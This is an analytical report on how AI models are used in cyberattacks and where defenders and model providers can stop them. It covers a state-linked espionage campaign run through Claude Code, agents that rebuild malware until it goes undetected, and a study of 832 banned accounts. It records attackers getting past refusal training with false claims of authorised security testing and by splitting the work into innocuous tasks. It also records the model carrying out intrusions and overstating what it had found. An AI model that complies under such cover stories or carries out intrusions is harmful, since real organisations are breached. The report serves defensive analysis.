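By early 2026, searching for bottlenecks had become standard advice among AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have each published a framework for managing extreme risks from their models. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum tells companies to set out clear kill chains, using Lockheed Martin's stages and ATT&CK, and to identify where an attacker would need AI or be greatly helped by it. It recommends that they then direct their safety work at those bottlenecks, for example by making a model refuse certain questions about software flaws. The Forum notes that a bottleneck can occur at any stage.

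The thresholds at which the companies promise extra safeguards mostly don't refer to stages. Some concern *uplift*, which is what an attacker achieves with AI beyond what the same attacker would achieve without it, and depend on whether a model lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Others depend on whether a model can run an attack from beginning to end by itself. Amazon's threshold, for instance, concerns a moderately skilled person finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation, while one of Meta's concerns automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best practice, with every patch installed and multi-factor login in place.

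OpenAI has a similar threshold. It rates a model "Critical", its top level, if the model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models that rating. It is harder to say whether the result also meets Meta's threshold, because Zero Energy is small for a company network and, as Frontier Model Forum admits, companies have not agreed on what counts as best practice.

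The Forum also finds that the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally set no threshold for help to skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the greatest harm. In contrast, the ten experts in DeepMind's research estimated the cost of attacks for a skilled professional, who can get through a difficult stage by spending more time and money. A beginner may be unable to write an exploit however much they spend. AI that writes mediocre exploits would greatly help the beginner but not the professional, so a company has to decide which attackers it is guarding against before it can identify the bottleneck stages.

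End-to-end thresholds also weaken the case for guarding a particular stage. Refusing requests at a bottleneck makes sense when a person asks a model for the one thing they can't do and does the rest without it. When an agent carries out the whole attack through a provider's service, the provider can see every stage and intervene at whichever one looks least like legitimate work.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

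A threshold shows whether a model can do something, but not how much harm will follow. SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried to go further in late 2025 with risk models that divide attacks into ATT&CK steps and estimate how AI changes the odds of success. These risk models produce numbers that a company could compare with the cost of a safeguard, but it is difficult to turn test scores into probabilities.

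Gemini's 2025 test scores can imply very different chances of a successful attack, depending on how many times the attacker can try each step. If an attack needs one success each at reconnaissance, malware development, exploitation and operational security, and the four scores are treated as probabilities, multiplying them gives about 0.0008, or one success in 1,200 attempts. If the attacker can try each step up to ten times, the chances of success at the four steps rise to 69%, 97%, 48% and 99% respectively, and their product is about 32%.

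Neither figure is right. A score of 1 in 16 means that the model solved one of 16 puzzles, and retrying won't help with puzzles that are beyond it. But an attacker can pick targets that the model can handle and have a person take over where it gets stuck. An estimate has to account for how much retries help and how freely the attacker can choose targets, and benchmark scores alone don't measure either.

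Ranges avoid some of this, because a run through a whole network measures the product directly and includes the model's recoveries from its own mistakes. But they help less with choosing a stage, since 12 successes in 12 runs don't show where the attack came closest to failing. The institute's count of steps completed in The Last Ones helps more, because it shows where models tend to get stuck.

Any such estimate also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length would have grown about 22-fold between the publication of DeepMind's framework in March 2025 and December 2026, and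 the newest models have exceeded the trend. A probability that experts assign to a step one year could be badly wrong by the next. It would also have to be used alongside the rate at which a security team interrupts attacks, which nobody has yet measured.

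## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

Nobody was defending AISI's test networks, so evidence about where defenders stop an AI-run attack has to come from attacks on real organisations. In the best-known case, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, found in mid-September 2025 that a group was using Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running software, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people who abuse AI) and believes the Chinese state sponsors it.

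According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in a news report excerpted by the AI Incident Database that up to four intrusions succeeded.

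### What Claude did and what people decided

The operators built a control program that split each intrusion into small technical tasks, handed them to separate instances of Claude, collected the results and chose the next task. Claude could use a web browser and run network scanners, password crackers and other open-source security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. The group relied on these tools far more than on its own malware.

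Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got past this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that gave little sign of the larger purpose.

A campaign began when a person entered a target. Claude then carried out reconnaissance on several targets in parallel, with almost no guidance, and catalogued hundreds of services. Next it looked for a way in. In one example Anthropic describes, Claude found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and reported back. An operator read the report and approved the attack, and Claude broke in. Claude's part took one to four hours and the operator's took two to ten minutes.

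Inside a network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tested them on other systems to find out which systems each could access. Operators reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude logged in, copied account details, created a new account for later access, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude's work took two to six hours, and an operator spent five to twenty minutes approving what to keep. Claude also documented the operation, and Anthropic has evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams.

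In these two examples, people supplied only 3% to 5% of the working time. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per target, according to its shorter post about the case. These figures exclude the work of building the control program. Klein said this was the hardest part and took the most human labour, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the intrusions would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

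The group had to build the control program only once and could then use it against 30 targets. In the formula for expected successes, the program mainly raises the number of attempts. Building one has become less of an obstacle since 2025, because anyone can now download agent frameworks that reproduce much of it, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Claude's errors slowed the work. It often overstated what it had found, reported credentials that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic says the operators therefore had to validate every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. That is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting a few minutes. Perhaps the quoted times leave out some of the checking, or perhaps software did much of it. A program can easily test whether a password works,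 but only a person with some knowledge of the target can tell whether a document is secret. Anthropic does not say how much time the group lost.

### Who stopped it, and how late

Anthropic, the provider, stopped the campaign. Logan Graham of Anthropic testified at a hearing in December 2025 that the company detected the group within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). One of several automated systems raised an alarm, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

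Up to 24 days may therefore have passed between the first attack and the last ban. Anthropic's two examples total three to ten hours of Claude's work, so attackers could complete a simple intrusion many times before being detected. By then, they had already completed the last stage of the chain at several targets.

When a congressman asked why detection had taken so long, Graham replied that the group had hidden its location behind a private network, misrepresented its purpose, and broken the attack into parts that looked harmless individually. It had also spread the parts over many accounts. A provider can connect one group's requests about many victims only after it has worked out that the accounts belong together. The group's sustained activity eventually gave it away. This supports Hutchins and colleagues' argument that persistence exposes an attacker, although here the provider benefited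 and the victims did not.

The congressman thought that any request to look for vulnerabilities should raise an immediate flag. Blocking such requests would do badly on Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because honest testers make them too. The request to sort a client's files by intelligence value least resembles honest work, since a hired tester has no reason to make it, but it comes at the end, when the thief already has the files. Checking the cover story looks more promising, because before any scanning begins, a provider can ask a supposed security firm to prove that it exists and that the target has agreed to the test.

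Most of the intrusions failed, and Anthropic does not say at which stage or why. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10% to 17% and noted that this could mean either that the targets' defences worked or that the AI-driven method had serious limits. The bans may also have cut off some attacks in progress. Each explanation favours a different safeguard. If patched servers stopped most attempts, the provider caught only what the targets' own protections missed. If Claude's errors stopped them, a better model would remove that obstacle even if the defences stayed the same. Without a count of failures by stage, nobody can calculate an interruption rate for any part of this campaign.

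### What each side could see

Anthropic could see the group's requests and Claude's answers, but nothing the group did without Claude. The targets could see traffic and logins, but not the instructions behind them. Anthropic did not publish any victim's logs, so the third column of this table is an inference from what Claude did.

| Phase | Visible to the provider | Visible to the target | Safeguards that could have acted |
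|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | The target's name and the claim of authorised testing | Nothing | API access: check the customer and the claim |
| Reconnaissance | Scanning of many organisations at once | Scans, among the many that any public server receives | API access; downstream: expose fewer services |
| Finding and using a flaw | Exploit code and test results | Odd requests, and a server contacting an unfamiliar address | API access; downstream: patch, restrict outgoing connections |
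| Credentials and lateral movement | Stolen passwords and attempts to use them | Valid accounts logging in to unusual systems | API access; downstream: multi-factor login, separate networks |
| Collecting data | Database queries and the sorting of results | Large exports and a new account | API access; downstream: export limits, alerts on new accounts |
| Documentation | A full written record of the attack | Nothing | API access |

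API access appears in every row because the group ran every phase through Claude. That depended on the model's weights being protected. Graham told the committee that Anthropic could detect and disrupt the operators because they had to use its systems. If the group had been able to run an equally good model on its own computers, the second column would be empty.

The other safeguard in the model itself, its training to refuse, could also have acted in every phase, but the attackers got past it with a false story. It did little better in the breach of Mexican government agencies, where one operator took 40 minutes to move Claude Code from refusing reconnaissance to carrying out live attacks, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Content provenance would not have helped in any phase, because the attack did not depend on anyone believing a text or a picture.

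In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, argues that defenders have lost their early warning because the campaign's opening stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where no target could see them. This is true of the research and exploit writing, which attackers have always done out of sight, but less so of reconnaissance, since a scan has to reach the server it examines.

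Lee's complaint about speed is stronger. He points out that the group had two weeks of access to an AI system that worked far faster than people do. However, he repeats a figure of thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had already corrected to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

The table also shows the limits of a ban. Banning the group's accounts stopped Claude from doing more work for it, but did not delete the account Claude had created in a victim's database or end the other teams' access. Only the victims could do that, and they had to know about the intrusion first. Anthropic's records therefore served both as grounds for the bans and as a list of organisations to warn.

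### A report without indicators

Security researchers harshly criticized the disclosure. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that it gave other defenders no indicators to search for on their own networks. He said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, that existing detections covered them, and that the operational impact "should likely be zero", according to a report excerpted by the AI Incident Database. According to the same excerpt, Anthropic did not answer requests for technical information from the news site BleepingComputer.

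According to The Stack, a security specialist who writes as djnn said such a report normally contains domain names, file fingerprints, the names of the tools and a mapping to ATT&CK. Anthropic had published none of them. The Stack contrasted this with reports from the previous month by OpenAI, which mapped attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, and by the security firm Volexity, which published indicators for another group with suspected links to China. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

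Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it, and had chosen not to publish them. Graham later told the committee that the recipients included other AI developers. This answers the charge that no indicators existed, but it doesn't help a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement. Seven months later, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) outlined the missing ATT&CK mapping, counting 30 techniques across 13 tactics and giving the group the maximum risk score of 100.

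Publishing indicators might have helped less than the critics supposed. The fingerprints of open-source tools are already public, and honest testers use the same tools. Addresses in a private relay network would have been useful, though perhaps not for long. Beaumont's point about existing detections also supports downstream safeguards, since it implies that an ordinary, well-monitored network could have noticed an AI agent using familiar tools. Several large organisations evidently noticed too late or not at all.

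Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attack but made the more damaging criticism. She wrote that nobody outside Anthropic could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary software could have done, how often people had intervened, or how reliable the output was. Those facts determine how much the AI helped the attackers, and Anthropic has still published only its own estimates of them.

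The attribution to China rests on undisclosed technical evidence and on the operators' behaviour. Their targets matched known Chinese interests, and they kept office hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested that it wanted to be seen. That is unlikely, because the group took trouble to hide its location. Graham's explanation, that Claude was very good at this kind of work, needs fewer assumptions.

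### Malware rebuilt until it passes

GTG-1002 used little malware, so it is a poor test of the 2011 argument that every detection forces an attacker to spend money on new tools. A much better test is a Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It focused on governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. It exported the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

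People approved individual steps in GTG-1002's campaign, whereas in GTG-20006's they mostly edited the written instructions that guided Claude Code and left the workflows to run. Some agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If one did, other agents altered and rebuilt the malware until nothing detected it. The group then put the new version on a disposable server for victims to download.

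Microsoft (2026) described part of the same activity in July under the name CaptiveCrunch and linked it to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, a group the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders had taken control of guest Wi-Fi networks, mainly in hotels. Travellers who connected saw false update messages that led them to install malware. Microsoft saw the group revise its main program rapidly. Another program, which stole passwords, still contained comments naming the Microsoft detections its author was trying to avoid. Microsoft took the comments' consistent style as a sign that AI had written the code.

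At the December hearing, Royal Hansen of Google described malware that uses a language model to rewrite itself while it runs, a development he called nascent. CSIS gives the example of LAMEHUG, a Russian program with built-in prompts for a language model, which the security company CrowdStrike did not judge meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. Using agents to rebuild a program before release is probably the greater threat for now, because the agents can fail repeatedly in private and the program that reaches the victim needs no connection to a model.

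Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden of detection back onto defenders, "at least in theory". Suppose, as an invented example, that security companies take three days to find a new version of some malware and distribute a signature, which is a pattern that security software uses to recognise a known malicious file. If the attacker takes two weeks to build a replacement, the malware goes undetected for 3 days in every 17, or 18% of the time. If agents rebuild it in an hour, it goes undetected for 72 hours in every 73, or 99% of the time. Cutting the defenders' three days to one would only bring that down to 96%.

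Some of GTG-20006's malware also froze security updates on the victim's computer, so new signatures never arrived.

### Which detections still work

The 2011 argument no longer holds for file signatures against a group like this one. But it also covered addresses and patterns of behaviour, and an agent cannot replace all of these as easily as it can rewrite a program.

Microsoft's advice to its customers relies heavily on detecting what the malware does. The group's main program registers itself as a service and schedules tasks so that it survives a restart. The password stealer disables a scanning feature and reads the browser's stored logins. Microsoft has alerts for each of these actions, whichever version of the file performs them. The agents could look for quieter ways to do these things, and the comments in the password stealer show that the group was already working around behavioural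 alerts. But a password stealer has to read the stored logins, so evading an alert on that action takes a new method, which is harder to produce than a new file.

Microsoft also published a search for "Cloud Sync Service", the false service name that the malware used, but names are weaker clues because an agent that learned of the search could change the name at once.

Defenders can also check logins, which for much of the group's work are the only place to look. The group mainly got in through device code phishing. The attacker starts a login on their own machine and persuades the victim to enter the resulting code on a genuine Microsoft page, which logs the attacker in. There is no malicious file to detect or rebuild. Multi-factor login does not reliably stop this, since the victim may complete the extra check for the attacker. Microsoft can still detect an unusual login of this type, and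 it advises organisations to block the method wherever they can. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, so rebuilding malware defeats a kind of detection that was already irrelevant to most intrusions.

Addresses and domains fall somewhere in between. The group used AI to register domains and set up servers, which makes them easier to replace. Yet Microsoft was still able to publish six addresses, four domains and two file fingerprints. It had first seen one of the addresses in February, and the same address apparently served the hotel operation, which began in May. Despite its automated workflows, the group reused equipment for months, much as Lockheed Martin's intruder did in 2009.

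The rebuilding also depends on feedback. GTG-20006's agents responded when a security product flagged their work, and they could test against any product the group could obtain. They could not run such tests against alerts sent quietly to a security team or against an analysis of logins on Microsoft's own servers. A defender who watches an intruder without visibly reacting gives the agents no feedback, but risks letting the theft continue.

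Finally, the group used Claude to rebuild its program, so Anthropic had a record of the requests behind each new version even when the file matched no signature. Repeatedly asking a model to alter a program until security software ignores it is much harder to explain as honest work than a single scan. Anthropic does not say how long it took to notice, or when it banned the accounts. Microsoft had observed the group's AI-assisted operations since February and still described the intrusions as ongoing on 31 July.

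## What 832 banned accounts show about the stages a model provider can see

Anthropic's records cover many more attackers than the two espionage groups. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers chose these 832 from a larger set because their records were detailed enough to analyse. They summarised what each account had done, picked out the attack techniques and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

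A provider could use such data to decide which requests to act on. It can refuse early requests, such as one for malware, or wait for later ones, which may be better evidence of an attack. Waiting leaves the victim exposed for longer.

### Adding instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What it rates |
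|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the interface lets a user automate it |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Risk formulas in security usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero, as in the chain formula. Guru and colleagues rejected multiplication because they wanted to know which accounts deserve attention. In one of their examples, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the beginner means no harm, even though the model has just made something dangerous. In the other, a person who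 clearly means harm has built working malware but has no known victim yet, which is when a provider would most like to step in.

They acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It therefore can't supply the success rates that the chain formula needs. Adding also lets a high number in one part make up for a zero in another. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, and ranks above an account with 18 for each, which scores 54 and may already have a victim. Multiplying would reverse the order. Adding is defensible for a company deciding whom to investigate first, since the 60-point account may be the one it can still stop. But an account with a high score, though worrying, has not necessarily done much damage.

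### Where attackers ask for help

Most of the accounts wanted help with preparing an attack and hiding it.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

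This fits the Google experts' estimate that weaponization takes the largest share of an attacker's budget. Because targets see little of what attackers do with public AI services, MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) suggests that defenders focus on related stages such as the break-in.

Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Privilege escalation (gaining greater rights on a system), exfiltration (getting data out) and impact (damage such as encrypting files) each made up less than 3%.

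AI may help attackers inside a network more than the banned accounts show. A ban ends the record, so if Anthropic bans someone in April for writing malware, nobody learns what they would have asked for in May. Attackers can also use a tool the model wrote early on in later stages, perhaps without asking the model for anything more. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion at a water utility where the intruder's main tool inside the network was a 17,000-line script that Claude had written. It had 49 modules, including ones for stealing credentials and escalating privileges.

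The figure for data collection supports the same conclusion. More than half of the accounts used Claude for data collection, a late stage in any kill chain, but many of them may have wanted password-stealing malware, which collects data automatically when it runs. An ATT&CK label doesn't show whether someone carried out a technique live or wrote a program to do it later, so early and late requests are harder to separate than the percentages suggest.

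### How telling a late request is

Lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Credential dumping, remote logins and web shells (hidden pages that let an intruder control a server) were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Spear phishing and evading defences were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts.

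Still, 9.6 points on a 100-point scale is a modest gap. If the scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, an illustrative figure, an account that used lateral movement would outscore one that did not about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between lateral movement and the score would also be about 0.21. Guru and colleagues report correlations of 0.27 for the number of techniques an account used and 0.28 for technical skill, and they call both weak predictors. The comparison is a little unfair, because a marker that so few accounts have seldom correlates strongly with anything. But a provider that ranked accounts by lateral movement alone might do no better than one that counted techniques.

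Part of the gap may also come from how the score is calculated. Anthropic's safety classifiers supply some of the impact points, and if they treat lateral movement as especially harmful, accounts that use it will automatically score higher. To avoid this problem with technical skill, the researchers removed it from the score before comparing the two, but they describe no such step for lateral movement. The score also gives more points for using the API or Claude Code than the chat window, yet the accounts' risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable across interfaces.

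The larger difficulty for a classifier is that the sample contains only banned accounts. The study separates dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones, but a provider must first separate attackers from honest customers, including security testers whose work involves lateral movement.

Suppose a provider has ten million customers, of whom 1,000 are attackers who make requests in the proportions that Guru and colleagues found. Suppose also that 2% of honest customers ask for code that resembles malware, for example because they work for a software company that disguises its programs to prevent copying. Another 0.1%, mostly testers, ask for help with lateral movement.

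| Request (customer numbers invented) | Attackers | Honest customers | Honest customers per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that resembles malware | 673 | 200,000 | 297 |
| Lateral movement | 65 | 10,000 | 154 |
| Lateral movement, unverified customers only | 65 | 500 | 8 |

On these numbers, the late request is about twice as strong a sign of an attacker as the early one, but more than 99% of the people who make it are still honest. The last row assumes that 95% of the honest customers who make the late request have verified their identity and that no attacker has. Verifying identity helps far more here than choosing the stage, but the provider would still find only 65 of its 1,000 attackers this way.

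### Blocking requests and checking customers

Anthropic now uses classifiers on its most capable models to block prohibited requests, such as developing ransomware or exfiltrating data in bulk, as they arrive. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals keep using the models for riskier work that attackers and defenders both do. Anthropic has also extended its detectors to the techniques associated with high ARiES scores. It is developing new signals that should detect agentic behaviour, such as a model carrying out many steps by itself or deciding where to go next in a network.

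Unlike banning an account, blocking a request lets the provider act before the step happens and without being sure who the customer is. GTG-1002's intrusions took hours, while the bans took days. But a blocked attacker can rephrase the request and try again, so the provider also needs bans and identity checks.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure what such a combination achieves. In its example, a developer gives a red team (people paid to get round the safeguards) a set of harmful requests and records how many each member gets answered in a given time. Real bans would keep interrupting the search, so the developer just tells members when they would have been banned and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then compares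 the total with the time a would-be attacker is willing to spend.

In a hypothetical example, an attack needs 50 forbidden answers and the provider bans an account after every five. If opening a new account takes ten minutes, replacing the ten banned accounts takes less than two hours. If identity checks raise that to 16 hours per account, it takes 160 hours, or four working weeks. An attacker who would save only three weeks by using the model then has no reason to use it.

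Clymer and colleagues had in mind novices with less than $30,000 to spend. State hackers might accept four weeks of delay, and they can set up a company that looks real. GTG-1002's operators already claimed to work for security firms. A verification scheme makes that lie more useful, because an attacker who gets through it faces fewer blocks than an ordinary customer. Other attackers may find it quicker to switch providers.

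### Whether attackers became more dangerous

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% of the sample in the first six months to 56% in the second. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist inside a network) rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and tool development by 12%. Anthropic interprets these changes as a shift from getting into systems towards working inside them. It also says that AI now does skilled work for unskilled people, since the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

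The share of accounts above a cut-off can jump when the average score rises only moderately. With the same assumed standard deviation of 12 points, a rise of about seven points in the average would take the share from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. The scoring scale may explain more, because up to 35 points depend largely on the model's capacity to enable harm, and Anthropic released better models during the year. The same request could have scored higher in early 2026 than in spring 2025 because Claude had improved. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would not show that the attackers had changed.

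The techniques changed little, which gives this reading some support. The median account used 16 in both halves of the year, and the most common ones stayed much the same. The 8.9% for account discovery is small if it is a relative change in the number of occurrences, as the wording suggests. A technique observed 100 times in the first half would appear 109 times in the second, and counts of that size vary by about ten by chance. If the figures are percentage points, they are much harder to dismiss.

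Outsiders can't check the scoring because the accounts' records are private. Anthropic chose the sample and wrote the rules, and Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts. Anthropic has since tuned its detectors to the techniques associated with high scores, so next year's banned accounts will probably show more of those techniques even if attackers don't change their behavior. Counting accounts can also mislead, because one group may use many, as GTG-1002 did. If Anthropic failed to link a group's accounts, the group would appear in the data as several minor offenders.

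A ban also doesn't show that an attack failed. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the breach of Mexican government systems, but it is not known who holds the records of 195 million taxpayers, according to VentureBeat. Any of the 832 bans may have come before, during or after an attack, so the study can't show how often bans interrupted attacks. The water utility's case shows more about what stopped the attacker. Claude compiled likely passwords from the vendor's documentation and details of the victim, then tried them on the interface to the control systems. None worked, and Dragos saw no further sign that the intruder had reached those systems.

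### An ordinary profile with a score of 100

GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's maximum score to its scaffolding. They point out that ATT&CK has no entry for an AI system that orchestrates a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next, or acts on those decisions without a person. They want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing tactics.

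MITRE's own record of the campaign shows the gap more clearly. MITRE had added the campaign to its catalogue in April, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. The record lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, including one for obtaining access to an AI model but none for orchestration. It also lists nothing under lateral movement, which was the best marker of danger in Anthropic's data. MITRE files the group's use of stolen logins on internal systems under valid accounts. It leaves out the remote logins and the exploitation of remote services that Guru and colleagues found, presumably because it worked from Anthropic's public reports.

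MITRE could reasonably resist a new category for orchestration, since using a stolen password is the same technique whether a person, a script or a model types it in. But ATT&CK already has entries for automated collection and automated exfiltration, so how an attacker does something can justify an entry. The usefulness of an orchestration entry depends on who reads it. Providers can see the orchestration and could use the entry to compare cases. Targets see only its effects, such as logins on several systems at once, faster than a person could manage. Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, calls for detection based on behaviour instead of traditional indicators. An ATT&CK entry would help with that only if MITRE could tie it to something in a target's logs.

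Anthropic said in June that it was discussing the matter with MITRE. The October version of ATT&CK has five more techniques and four more sub-techniques for company networks than the April version, but MITRE's summary of the release doesn't mention orchestration. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, also counts nine additions, including prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. That is an attack on an AI system rather than an attack that uses one. MITRE's separate catalogue, ATLAS, doesn't fill the gap either, because it is a resource on adversaries who target AI (Cunningham, 2026).

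Scaffolding may not remain a good marker of skill for long, because attackers can now get it ready-made. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) already offers advice on stopping intruders who use ARTEX and similar automated penetration testing frameworks. Providers would still have reason to look for orchestration because it makes attacks faster, but it would be weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

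### Verizon's reading of the same accounts

Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report, published in May 2026, used a slightly smaller version of the data. According to the security firm SOCRadar, it covered 793 attackers. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. Anthropic gave Verizon 11 months of data and added a twelfth month for its own study. The two analyses share most of their evidence, so their agreement on the number of techniques is not independent confirmation.

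Verizon found that most AI-assisted malware development used well-known techniques with many published examples, as theCUBE Research reports, and that fewer than 2.5% of observations involved techniques with few examples. Of the techniques for getting into a network, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "currently operational", meaning that it automated and scaled up methods that defenders already knew how to detect. Verizon added that AI's rapid progress might make this assessment obsolete, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

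*Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (THE Journal, 2026) also reports more speed and scale but the same methods of attack, based on research released around August's Black Hat security conference. Britain's NCSC said much the same in the autumn. But Verizon's method favours that finding, because sorting attacks into a catalogue of known techniques will mostly turn up known techniques. All 13,873 observations in the later study fitted ATT&CK. An attack whose novelty lay in how it combined the steps, as Anthropic believes of GTG-1002's, would look familiar when each step is classified separately. The data are also too old to cover the models that broke into AISI's hardest range.

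If the techniques really are familiar, the safeguards that targets already have can stop them, provided they act in time, which is the harder condition to meet. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Exploited flaws began 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. If an organisation takes a month to install a patch, an attacker may have exploited the flaw and left before the patch is in place.

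## The 2026 FortiGate campaign and where defenders stop ransomware

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group of modest skill gained access to more than 600 FortiGate devices in more than 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. FortiGate devices are firewalls, which control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The attacker came up against ordinary protections and left a record of the results on an open server. Amazon's investigators think the motive was money and know of no link to a government.

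The investigators found the attacker's server, which held tools, AI-written attack plans, settings stolen from victims and the attacker's notes on what had failed. Reports on AI-assisted attacks seldom contain much about failure, so the notes are unusually helpful for finding the stages where a campaign failed.

### From the firewall to the backups

The attacker used software to search the internet for the firewalls' management pages and try commonly reused passwords. This worked where owners had left the page open to the internet and required only a password. The attacker did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls, and got into about 15 devices a day for 39 days.

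A firewall's settings file is more useful to an intruder than the firewall itself because it contains recoverable passwords for staff who connect from home, administrators' credentials and a map of the network behind the device. The attacker used AI to write scripts that decrypted and sorted these files, so breaking into a firewall with one weak password also accomplished much of the reconnaissance and credential theft.

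The attacker then logged in as a member of staff would and ran a scanning program that AI had helped to write to find domain controllers, the servers that check logins on a Windows network. In several organisations the attacker copied the complete database of credentials. The attacker then targeted the backup servers. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key, and it works best on victims who can't restore the files themselves. AWS describes the attacks as consistent with preparation for ransomware but reports no case in which the attacker encrypted anything.

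| Stage | What let the attacker through | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Entry at the firewall | Open management page, reused password, no second factor | No record of failed logins |
| Reading the settings file | Passwords stored in recoverable form | Nothing reported |
| Mapping the network | A valid remote login | Program failed in unusual cases |
| Taking over the domain | Weak or reused administrator password in at least one case | Nothing reported in the confirmed cases |
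| Exploiting flaws in other servers | Only the simplest automated attacks worked | Patches, closed ports, flaws absent from the installed version |
| Reaching the backups | Tools for extracting stored credentials | Known flaws in backup software were among the failed attempts |

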